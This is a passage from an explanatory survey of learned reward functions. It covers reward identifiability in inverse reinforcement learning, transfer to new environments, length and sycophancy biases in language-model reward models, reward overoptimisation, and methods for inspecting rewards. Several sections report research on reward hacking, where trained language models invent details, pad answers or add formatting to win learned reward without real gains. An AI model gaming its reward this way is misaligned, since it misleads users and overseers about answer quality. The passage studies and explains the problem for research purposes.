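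A bonus for facing the goal depends only on the state, so restricting the reward to states does not exclude it, but the second condition does. The expert in this theory chooses better actions more often but not always, so its exact action probabilities indicate how much better each action is, and even a small bonus would change them. A limited number of demonstrations gives only rough estimates of these probabilities, so a small bonus could go undetected. That bonus might be too small to cause harm on a clear path but large enough to do so once a new wall forces a detour.

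AIRL's own guarantee is even narrower. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a globally optimal fit, which training may not find.

Another approach is to watch experts with the same goal in several environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments are different enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. It also shows that no number of experts can determine the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, because an expert will act the same way whether or not it gets a bonus for sunshine. Such a bonus is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the weather. The paper also gives conditions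 under which an ambiguous reward still leads to the best policy in a new environment.

Passing this test may not be enough when the data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, only one of which earns reward. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect on where it goes, so it acts at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits its behaviour perfectly. In the second, one action has a tiny effect, which is enough to pass the test, but the reversed reward still fits almost perfectly. In a third, the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, and the reversed reward makes it leave.

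Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. The more the environments differ, the smaller the possible loss in a new one. They tested this in a grid world where wind could push the agent off course, using demonstrations from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. The learned reward transferred better to a south wind when the demonstration winds were stronger, because the two training environments then differed more. They also prove that a reward learned in just one environment works approximately in others with very similar dynamics.

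More demonstrations cannot make up for a lack of variety in the training environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other comes from aspects of the reward that don't affect the expert's behaviour in any of the training environments, and it stays the same regardless of the number of demonstrations.

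In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.03 when they came from ten environments in turn. With another set of ten environments, some nearly redundant and others very unusual, taking turns only reduced the loss from 0.24 to 0.20, while choosing the most informative environment each time reduced it to 0.13.

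When Villin and colleagues applied this selection method to mazes, it often chose ones with no route to any goal. An expert in an open but unsolvable maze wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally. The same idea would work for the car, because an expert that could not reach the goal would turn towards it only if it cared about facing the goal and not just about arriving.

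These results concern demonstrations. Preference labels can determine more about a reward, but not its values for transitions that cannot occur in the training environment. If a new wall makes it possible to turn left and stay in place, the old labels don't constrain the learned reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for demonstrations. If the reward may depend on the next state, then for any values we choose for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward with those values fits the old behaviour perfectly.

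### What else has to stay the same

An incidental reward that helps an agent can become harmful if there is a change in the starting positions, the dynamics, or how runs end. The same can happen if the agent discounts the future differently or gets better at exploiting the reward.

In CartPole, the agent's behaviour can depend on when a run ends. If a run ended whenever the cart left the track, an agent rewarded only for an upright pole would lose all later reward by drifting off. It would then have a reason to stay on the track, even though the learned reward does not depend on the cart's position. It would not have that reason if the run continued. Ending runs early can have the opposite effect on the car. A reward for facing the goal may be safe in runs of fixed length but keep the car from ever reaching the goal if runs end there.

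A change in the discount factor can have a similar effect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data which leave potential-based shaping undetermined cannot guarantee a reward that works with a different discount factor. Suppose a car receives 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and its learned reward includes shaping for a discount factor of 0.99. The potential is 2 when the car faces the goal and 0 after it arrives. A car that is already facing the goal, one step away, has these options:

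| Discount factor used in training | Drive to the goal now | Stand and face it forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.02 / 0.01 = −2 |
| 0.9 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.02 / 0.1 = −0.2 |

The car loses 0.02 per step by standing still in both rows, because the potential of 2 shrinks by 1 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, these small losses add up to more than the loss from arriving. With a factor of 0.9, the car discounts them so heavily that it does better by never arriving.

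*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a new discount factor and new dynamics as versions of the same problem. It proposes accounting for the new environment while estimating the reward, instead of estimating the reward first and then training on it.

A new or better-trained agent can also expose a fault in a learned reward, even when the environment has not changed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that rewards learned from preferences could fail to train a new agent from scratch. How badly they failed could depend on the reward model's design and the trajectories in the dataset. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing learned rewards on newly trained agents more often, since most earlier studies had scored only the agent that learned alongside the reward.

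*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes such a test for rewards that its authors had corrected using preferences. They trained new agents on these rewards, some for much longer than during the correction. Longer training improved the results in a simulation of pandemic policy but worsened them in a simulation of blood glucose control, even though the reward and the environment had not changed. The authors advise training a new agent for as many steps as were used during the correction.

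## Length, format and other incidental features in rewards for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the finished answer is the trajectory. A judge compares pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each whole answer a single score.

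The preferred answer may be correct, but it may also be longer, contain more lists, sound more confident or agree more with the user. If these features usually accompany correct answers in the data, the label does not show whether the judge valued correctness or one of these features. Training usually applies the single score to every token, so rewarding a correct answer that has a bulleted list makes the model more likely to write lists as well as correct answers.

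A bonus for turning towards the goal could cancel out over the car's run, but a bonus for length cannot cancel out when the whole answer counts as one step. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential-based shaping then only adds the same amount to every answer to a question. A bonus for length or lists differs between answers to the same question, so it can change which answer is best.

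By 2024, Prasann Singhal and others had documented that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. Researchers now track many more features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-type markers, and measures the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the question.

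### Regressing rewards on features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate how much a reward model pays for each feature. They fit the regression

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, x_\tau(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$ in pair $i$, and $x_\tau(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for everything the two texts in a pair share, such as the question. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature's imprint, is the estimated difference in reward between a text with the feature and one without it when the other listed features are equal.

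Revel and colleagues applied this to 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler features" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one of which had been trained on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without this training and 2.09 with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without it and 0.81 with it, so the trained model still rewarded eloquence, but less.

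In 26 per cent of pairs, the trained model gave the higher reward to the answer people had rejected. Some of the human labels for these pairs may be doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people in 86 per cent of the pairs on which it had a preference when both reward models also agreed with them, but in only 34 per cent when both reward models disagreed with them.

A regression shows which features accompany high rewards, but not whether changing a feature would change the reward. Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite 1 per cent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only sentiment had a clear effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13 per cent when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12 per cent when the rejected answer became more positive.

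The method can only find features that someone has listed, and its results depend on the labels. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by changing one feature of an answer at a time. To test length, they compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of similar length, and then with wordy versions of the correct answers. The normal answers averaged 171 to 184 words, and the wordy ones averaged 477.

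The oldest model, also from OpenAssistant, could not tell correct from incorrect answers of normal length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

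All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, the models gave the higher score to the one that expressed no doubt.

To test for agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the question. They used only questions that the reward model had judged correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then preferred the suggested answer.

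| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A good reward model would score 0 per cent in the first column and 100 per cent in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to 100 per cent in the second column but also follows more than half of the wrong suggestions, so high agreement with correct users does not show that a model can tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

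Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so their reasons for preferring an answer can be checked. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check this reasoning on three benchmarks and found it unsound in 37 to 62 per cent of one model's correct verdicts and 20 to 40 per cent of another's. Accuracy measured against labels counts all of these verdicts as correct.

### What language models learn from these rewards

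Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models on learned rewards and measured how much of the gain was real. They used two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and built a reward model on each. Both reward models predicted about 80 per cent of held-out labels. The average score of two larger reward models served as the true reward. The share of the gain that the true reward does not support is

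$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\Delta_{\text{learned}}}$$

with both gains in standard deviations. If the learned reward rises by 2 and the true reward by 1.2, the unsupported share is 40 per cent. After 600 training steps, this share was 41 and 43 per cent for the Qwen language models and 61 and 66 per cent for the Llama ones.

Wang and colleagues then asked the trained models factual questions and questions about nonexistent things, such as invented studies, laws and towns. An honest answer to the second kind would be that the model cannot verify the item.

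| Language model | Reward model | Facts answered correctly | Facts left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The two reward models had the same accuracy, but the language models trained with them learned opposite habits. Among the answers the language models gave before training, the Qwen reward model scored those with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than those that honestly expressed uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, so the language models stopped answering and explained how to look the answer up. Neither reward model could check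 facts, and correct answers became rarer in all four cases.

Agreement with the user did not increase. Answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion had a true reward 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than answers that did not, but received about the same learned reward. The learned reward therefore failed to penalise the error, but did not encourage it either.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of formatting by removing it from finished answers and scoring them again. Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the unsupported gain when both models were Qwen, but at most 4 per cent with the Llama reward model. Length accounted for 14 to 30 per cent, and in one case the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The length estimate is based on correlation and overlaps with the formatting estimate.

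Larger public models also drift towards formatting. In three model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of answers with such formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. It did not rise further in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

The true reward in this experiment is imperfect. It combines the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, which penalise doubt and follow about a quarter to a third of users' wrong suggestions. But independent judge models agreed with it on about 86 per cent of test pairs. After the Qwen model was trained with the Qwen reward model, the judges also preferred its new answers to its earlier ones two times out of three, so training on this flawed reward still improved typical answers.

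### How quality rises and then falls

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned reward more strongly. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces this in a model small enough to calculate exactly. A learned reward overvalues two bad answers that are rare at the start. Optimisation first shifts probability towards good answers, which raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, and then towards the two bad answers, which lowers it to 0.40. If the most overvalued answer is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning. An incidental feature therefore does harm early if the starting model already produces many bad answers that have it.

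More preference labels delay the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The model assumes that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, stronger optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit errors in the learned reward. If $p$ is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent.

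They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question. The highest true reward they reached grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. This formula explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest reward model, but a formula using $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well. The experiment selected answers instead of training a language model, so it does not show how training would change the answers.

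The true reward can level off during training instead of declining. In the first run by Wang and colleagues with Qwen for both models, the true reward peaked at step 370 and stayed flat until step 600, while the learned reward kept rising. They attribute this plateau to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the true reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with two stronger penalties.

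### Why a less accurate reward can train a better model

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. The speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the language model is likely to write. If a model can adjust the probability of each answer separately, one step of training changes the adjustable score behind answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big)$$

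where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the answer and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$ is the average reward.

Suppose a model writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes a terrible one.

| | Good | Mediocre | Terrible | Pairs ranked correctly | Push towards the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.005 |
| Reward B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |

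Both rewards have the same range, but reward A uses nearly all of it to distinguish an answer that hardly ever occurs from the others. Reward B has a ranking error, but it still pushes the model towards the good answer 100 times as strongly as reward A does.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the language model's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks answers perfectly. Because the variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to give, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another.

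The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards, scaled to be comparable. Some reward models learned from labels on that language model's answers, and others from labels on answers in an existing dataset. The researchers also compressed the true reward so that it ranked the answers in the same order but gave them nearly equal scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
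|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward was less effective than training on a learned one. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could fall. Learned rewards therefore help agents with limited training, much as shaping helps agents that plan only a few steps ahead.

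In this experiment, the learned rewards with higher variance were also more accurate on the model's own answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of variance. Comparing the compressed reward with the true reward does, because the two differ only in how far apart they score the answers.

An incidental feature can increase the variance of the learned reward. For example, a reward for length gives different scores to answers that are equally good. The added variance makes the learned reward rise faster, but the true reward rises with it only if longer answers also tend to be better. Razin and colleagues did not examine which features produced the variance. They found that a public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model they tried and produced the largest gain in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate for this to lead to a higher true reward.

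Reward variance matters much less when a system writes many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The margin between scores then doesn't affect which answer is kept, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Random and wrong rewards that improved mathematics

A model can also improve on a reward that carries no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems under five reward rules. The researchers chose these rules rather than learning the rewards from judgements, so the results aren't direct evidence of how reward models pick up features. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, from a starting score of 49.4 per cent.

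| Rule for giving a reward | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +29.1 |
| The answer matches the original model's most common one | +27.1 |
| The answer matches a particular wrong one | +24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| The answer is in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The same uninformative rewards barely improved models from the Llama and OLMo families, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasoned by writing computer code, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9 per cent of problems when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it did not. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent, even with uninformative rewards.

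More frequent code cannot be the whole explanation. At 90 per cent code and unchanged accuracy for each kind of answer, the overall score would be

$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 = 57.6$$

per cent, a gain of about 8 points. The coin flip brought 21, so the model must also have solved more problems within at least one of the two kinds of answer.

Random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else must determine the direction of change. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability to a fixed proportion of its current value. With a limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. This asymmetry can strengthen habits the model already has.

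*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on a competition held after the model's training data ended.

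*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and reports gains in other model families. It attributes these gains to the strength of the starting model, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers of this kind understated the models' starting scores and so exaggerated the gains.

The latest evidence suggests that neither clipping nor a leaked test fully explains the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a training stage with more mathematics. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version improved by an average of 4.5 points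 over 16 runs and the earlier one by 0.6. The later version's best run went from 13.5 to 80 per cent. Random rewards therefore produce large gains in only a few runs, and the chance of such a gain depends on what the model has already learned.

A reward that carries some information can still help a model learn despite many errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. In most settings, performance changed little when up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Qwen tolerated up to 70 per cent in mathematics and science but got worse at 50 per cent on graph problems, as did Llama. Better test scores are therefore weak evidence that the reward measures the right thing.

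### Training a reward model to ignore a feature

The simplest way to counter a preference for long answers is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence unchanged. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models already score them poorly.

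*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead changes the training data. It uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that should matter, and labels the better one. It also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model should learn not to score one higher for its length or style. For a tie, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both scores are equal. If the longer answer scores 2 higher, the loss is 1.13, and training pushes the scores together.

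*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents CausalRM, a method that separates a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should determine the reward and a part for features such as length. On mathematics problems, the average reward was almost the same for short and long answers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Adding flattering phrases to test answers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones.

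Rewards can have little correlation with a feature such as length across all questions, even when the reward model prefers shorter or longer answers to each question. The preference within a question is what matters when a model chooses between answers. Lamparth and colleagues found this problem with an earlier correction for length. Over a whole test set, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, it left the four newest reward models favouring short answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their preference for short or long answers had been before the correction.

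## How to inspect a learned reward and break the correlation

A learned reward that is higher when a car faces its goal may or may not be a problem. The extra reward might come from potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, or it might be a bonus for every step the car spends facing the goal, which can keep the car from ever arriving. The reward rises in both cases when the car turns towards the goal, so the rise alone doesn't show which one applies.

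Subtracting the true reward from the learned one does not reliably show whether they lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Conversely, two rewards that are both close to zero everywhere differ very little, yet the best behaviour under one can be the opposite of the best behaviour under the other.

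### Comparing rewards without their shaping

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Adam Gleave and others, introduced a distance that ignores both scale and potential-based shaping. It is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation first replaces each reward function $R$ with a standardised version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

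Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward of every step that leaves state $s$. The average reward for leaving $s$ therefore includes $-\Phi(s)$, and the formula uses these averages to cancel the shaping. The last term removes any constant.

EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

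Suppose a step can end with the car facing away from the goal, facing the goal, or at the goal, with true rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If all combinations of start and end are equally common in the sample, adding a reward for facing the goal gives the distances below. The last two columns show the best behaviour with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Extra reward for facing | EPIC distance | If the car can stay at the goal and keep earning | If the run ends at the goal |
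|---|---|---|---|
| A potential of 1 | 0 | Drive there | Drive there |
| 0.02 per step | 0.009 | Drive there | Never arrive |
| 0.5 per step | 0.26 | Drive there | Never arrive |

The potential is harmless, and it does not affect the EPIC distance. But the agent fails completely in one task at a distance of 0.009 and behaves perfectly in the other at 0.26. EPIC does not account for how actions change the state, so it cannot distinguish the two tasks.

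Gleave and the other authors prove a limit on the harm. An agent that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

of true return, where $\|R\|_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is large if the agents spend much of their time on steps that are rare in the sample. In the task where the car can stay at the goal, $K$ is at most 9, and the bound for 0.02 per step is about 73 out of a possible 100. The actual loss is zero. In the task where the run ends, the sample would also have to include what happens after arrival for the bound to apply.

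The EPIC distance between two rewards also depends on where the sampled steps come from. To show this, the researchers wrote a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, calculated on steps from three sources, and the true return of agents trained on it.

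| Reward | Random agent's steps | Expert's steps | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to preference labels | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's steps because the expert never goes near the false goal. A random agent seldom gets there either. The mixture exposes the fault because its runs often get round the wall with the expert's help and then stray from the direct route. Similarly, recordings in which every car that faces the goal also reaches it would hide a reward for facing the goal.

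Sampling very broadly also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's averages include steps unlike any in the training data, where a learned reward is inaccurate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a grid of 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, although an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to the missing steps.

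Skalse and colleagues take the environment's dynamics into account instead. They show that EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case loss as they define it, whereas their own distances guarantee both. Their method requires knowing or estimating the dynamics, and the result holds only for that environment. EPIC's own bound is weaker but also applies to new environments, provided the sample covers the steps that agents take there.

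### Simplifying a reward before reading it

All these distances need a true reward for comparison, which is usually missing where reward learning is most useful. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose removing the shaping and then looking at what is left. Their program searches for the potential that makes the reward as simple as possible, for instance by bringing most rewards close to zero:

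$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\hat r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big|$$

The resulting reward has the same best policy as the original. One test used a grid of 100 squares where only the goal gave a reward. Adding various kinds of shaping made the reward hard to recognise, but the program recovered something close to the original each time, even when the shaping was random.

Rewards learned from preference labels in the same grid still looked noisy after simplification, and rewards learned with AIRL differed even more from the true one. Jenner and Gleave take this as evidence of real errors, since no potential could remove them. In a task where a car must climb a hill, simplification made the learned rewards much easier to read, especially when the simulated judge had also rewarded progress.

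The facing example shows what simplification can reveal about a payment that is not shaping. Suppose a car receives 1 for arriving, which ends the run, and 0.02 for every step that ends with it facing the goal. Adding a potential of 2 for facing gives an equivalent reward:

| Step | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep facing the goal | 0.02 | 0 |
| Turn towards the goal | 0.02 | 2 |
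| Turn away from the goal | 0 | −2 |
| Arrive while facing the goal | 1 | −1 |

In the equivalent version of the reward, arriving earns −1 and standing still earns 0, so the car should stay where it is. This is harder to see in the original version, which looks sensible because it gives a large reward for arriving and a small one for facing. If the reward for facing were 0.005, a potential of 0.5 would cancel it, and arriving would still earn 0.5.

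A potential can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified reward. Anyone using the simplified reward to predict what a real agent will learn needs to allow for this.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

When the reward is a neural network, researchers can make a saliency map, a picture of how strongly the network's output responds to each part of the input. Michaud and colleagues used such maps to find the fault in their grid world's learned reward, which depended only on whether a goal block was visible.

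The reward network received one image from before each step and one from after it. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the network hardly used the first image, so it could not be following that rule. The researchers guessed the rule it followed and tested the guess on images they had edited by hand. Removing the goal block brought the reward to almost 1, even though the agent had reached nothing. With a second block elsewhere, reaching the first one earned about 0, and with many blocks the reward was negative.

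In the Atari game Breakout, the map highlighted the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, it highlighted the score display. That display changes at the moment the player earns points, so the network could predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be used this way.

Hiding the score made the learned reward for Seaquest much noisier, as expected from the map. An agent trained on the learned reward scored 712 points with the score visible and 540 with it hidden, which were 41 and 58 per cent of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved under the same conditions. The feature found with the map was indeed incidental, but losing it did not make the learned reward any worse relative to the true one.

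Saliency maps in general are limited because they treat every change in the reward alike, whether or not it affects what the agent should do. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy the same, but swapping the rewards of the two best states can change it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a reward may be faulty even when inspection finds no fault.

### Trees and pairs of trajectories

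A reward tree is easier to inspect because people can read its tests before training an agent. By reading the tests, Kalra and Brown noticed that their CartPole reward ignored the cart's position. Tests on images have no simple description, so they sort the recorded screens by how likely a test is to send each one to the left or right branch, and a person looks for what changes across the sorted screens.

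Their trees can produce a reward in two ways. Averaging over all the leaves gives a reward that changes gradually, which often helps an agent learn, but nobody can trace that reward to a few decisions. Using only the most probable leaf makes the reward traceable but more abrupt. Even a perfectly readable tree doesn't show whether a feature in the reward will do harm. Bewley and Lecue could see from one of their trees that the car earned more for facing its goal, and from another that it earned more for facing away, but they could tell how much either mattered only from how the trained agents drove.

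*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a program that generates comparisons automatically. It takes part of a run, goes back to the first state of that part and makes the agent act differently from there. A person then sees both versions with their average rewards and can guess which difference in behaviour accounts for the difference in reward. The program gives priority to alternatives that are plausible, short and similar to the original but earn a clearly different reward.

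One test of this used a reward learned from expert runs in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the human reader. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60 to the actual rewards. It learned more from pairs found by a careful search than from randomly generated ones, and a large difference in reward within a pair mattered most.

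The pairs contain usable information but leave much of the reward unexplained. Wehner and colleagues studied one reward in one environment and did not test whether people learn anything from the pairs. Their program also shows the average reward per step, which is the same whether a car faces its goal for ten steps or a hundred. A reward for facing the goal is dangerous because it adds up over many steps, and the average doesn't show that total.

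### A test for the car that faces its goal

A more direct way to test a suspected feature is to construct the trajectories that the data lack. Facing the goal and reaching it are correlated in the recordings, so the test needs runs where the car does one without the other. A simulator can produce these runs by placing the car as needed, without an agent having to be trained first.

Suppose a car's true reward is 0.5 per step at the goal. One learned reward gives 0.2 per step for facing the goal and 0.1 per step for being there. Another gives the true reward plus a potential of 1 for facing the goal. The table shows their undiscounted returns for a car that starts facing away from the goal.

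| Run | True reward | Payment per step | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the goal for 10 steps, never arrives | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Faces the goal for 20 steps, never arrives | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Faces the goal for 10 steps, then turns away | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverses to the goal and stays 4 steps, never facing it | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

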